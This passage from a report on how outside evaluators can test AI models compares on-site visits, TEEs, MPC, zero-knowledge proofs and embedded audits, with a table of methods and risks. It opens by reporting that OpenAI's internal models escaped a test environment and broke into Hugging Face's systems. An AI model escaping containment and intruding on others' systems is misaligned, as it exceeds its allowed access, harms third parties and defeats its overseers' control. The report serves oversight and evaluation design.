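That summer, METR and the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI after its internal models had escaped a test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The visit shows that on-site access isn't enough. The evaluators couldn't question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

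Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend continuous assessments with public reports at least every three months. This would take much more staff time on both sides than a visit of a few weeks. An evaluator may also see developer secrets unrelated to the assessment, so Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work, limiting what they can take home, and making them wait before they work for a competitor.

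On-site work protects the weights well, because they never leave the developer's systems. It does little to keep a test secret, since the developer runs the computers and may be watching the evaluator. If the two methods were combined, an evaluator in the building could inspect and seal the server before a TEE test, which would make it harder for the developer to attach one of the cheap circuit boards that break the TEE's protection.

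### Choosing a method

Where several methods would work, the cheapest is usually the best. The table starts with the easier cases:

| Situation | Method | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| The model is open-weight | The evaluator runs it on its own computers | The developer may offer a different version to the public |
| The questions are easy to replace | API access with a zero-logging contract | The evaluator can't see a breach |
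| Both sides trust the same institution | That institution runs the test | One break-in exposes both the model and the test |
| The evaluator fears accidents more than cheating, and will test often | A TEE, with the evaluator checking the attestation | A determined developer with access to the hardware |
| The questions are dangerous or irreplaceable, and the developer might cheat | A TEE on a neutral host, or no test | Hardware attacks by the host |
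| The model is small, and the two sides trust neither hardware nor a third party | MPC | A side that doesn't follow the procedure |
| A regulator needs proof of which model gave an answer, and the developer may see the question | Zero-knowledge proofs for a sample of answers | Rare substitutions; too slow for large models |
| The evaluator needs to study activations | On-site work now; an interface like Pour Demain's once it has been tested | Leaks of weights or architecture through the results |
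| The audit concerns the company's monitoring, security or conduct | An embedded assessment | The company controls what the evaluators see |
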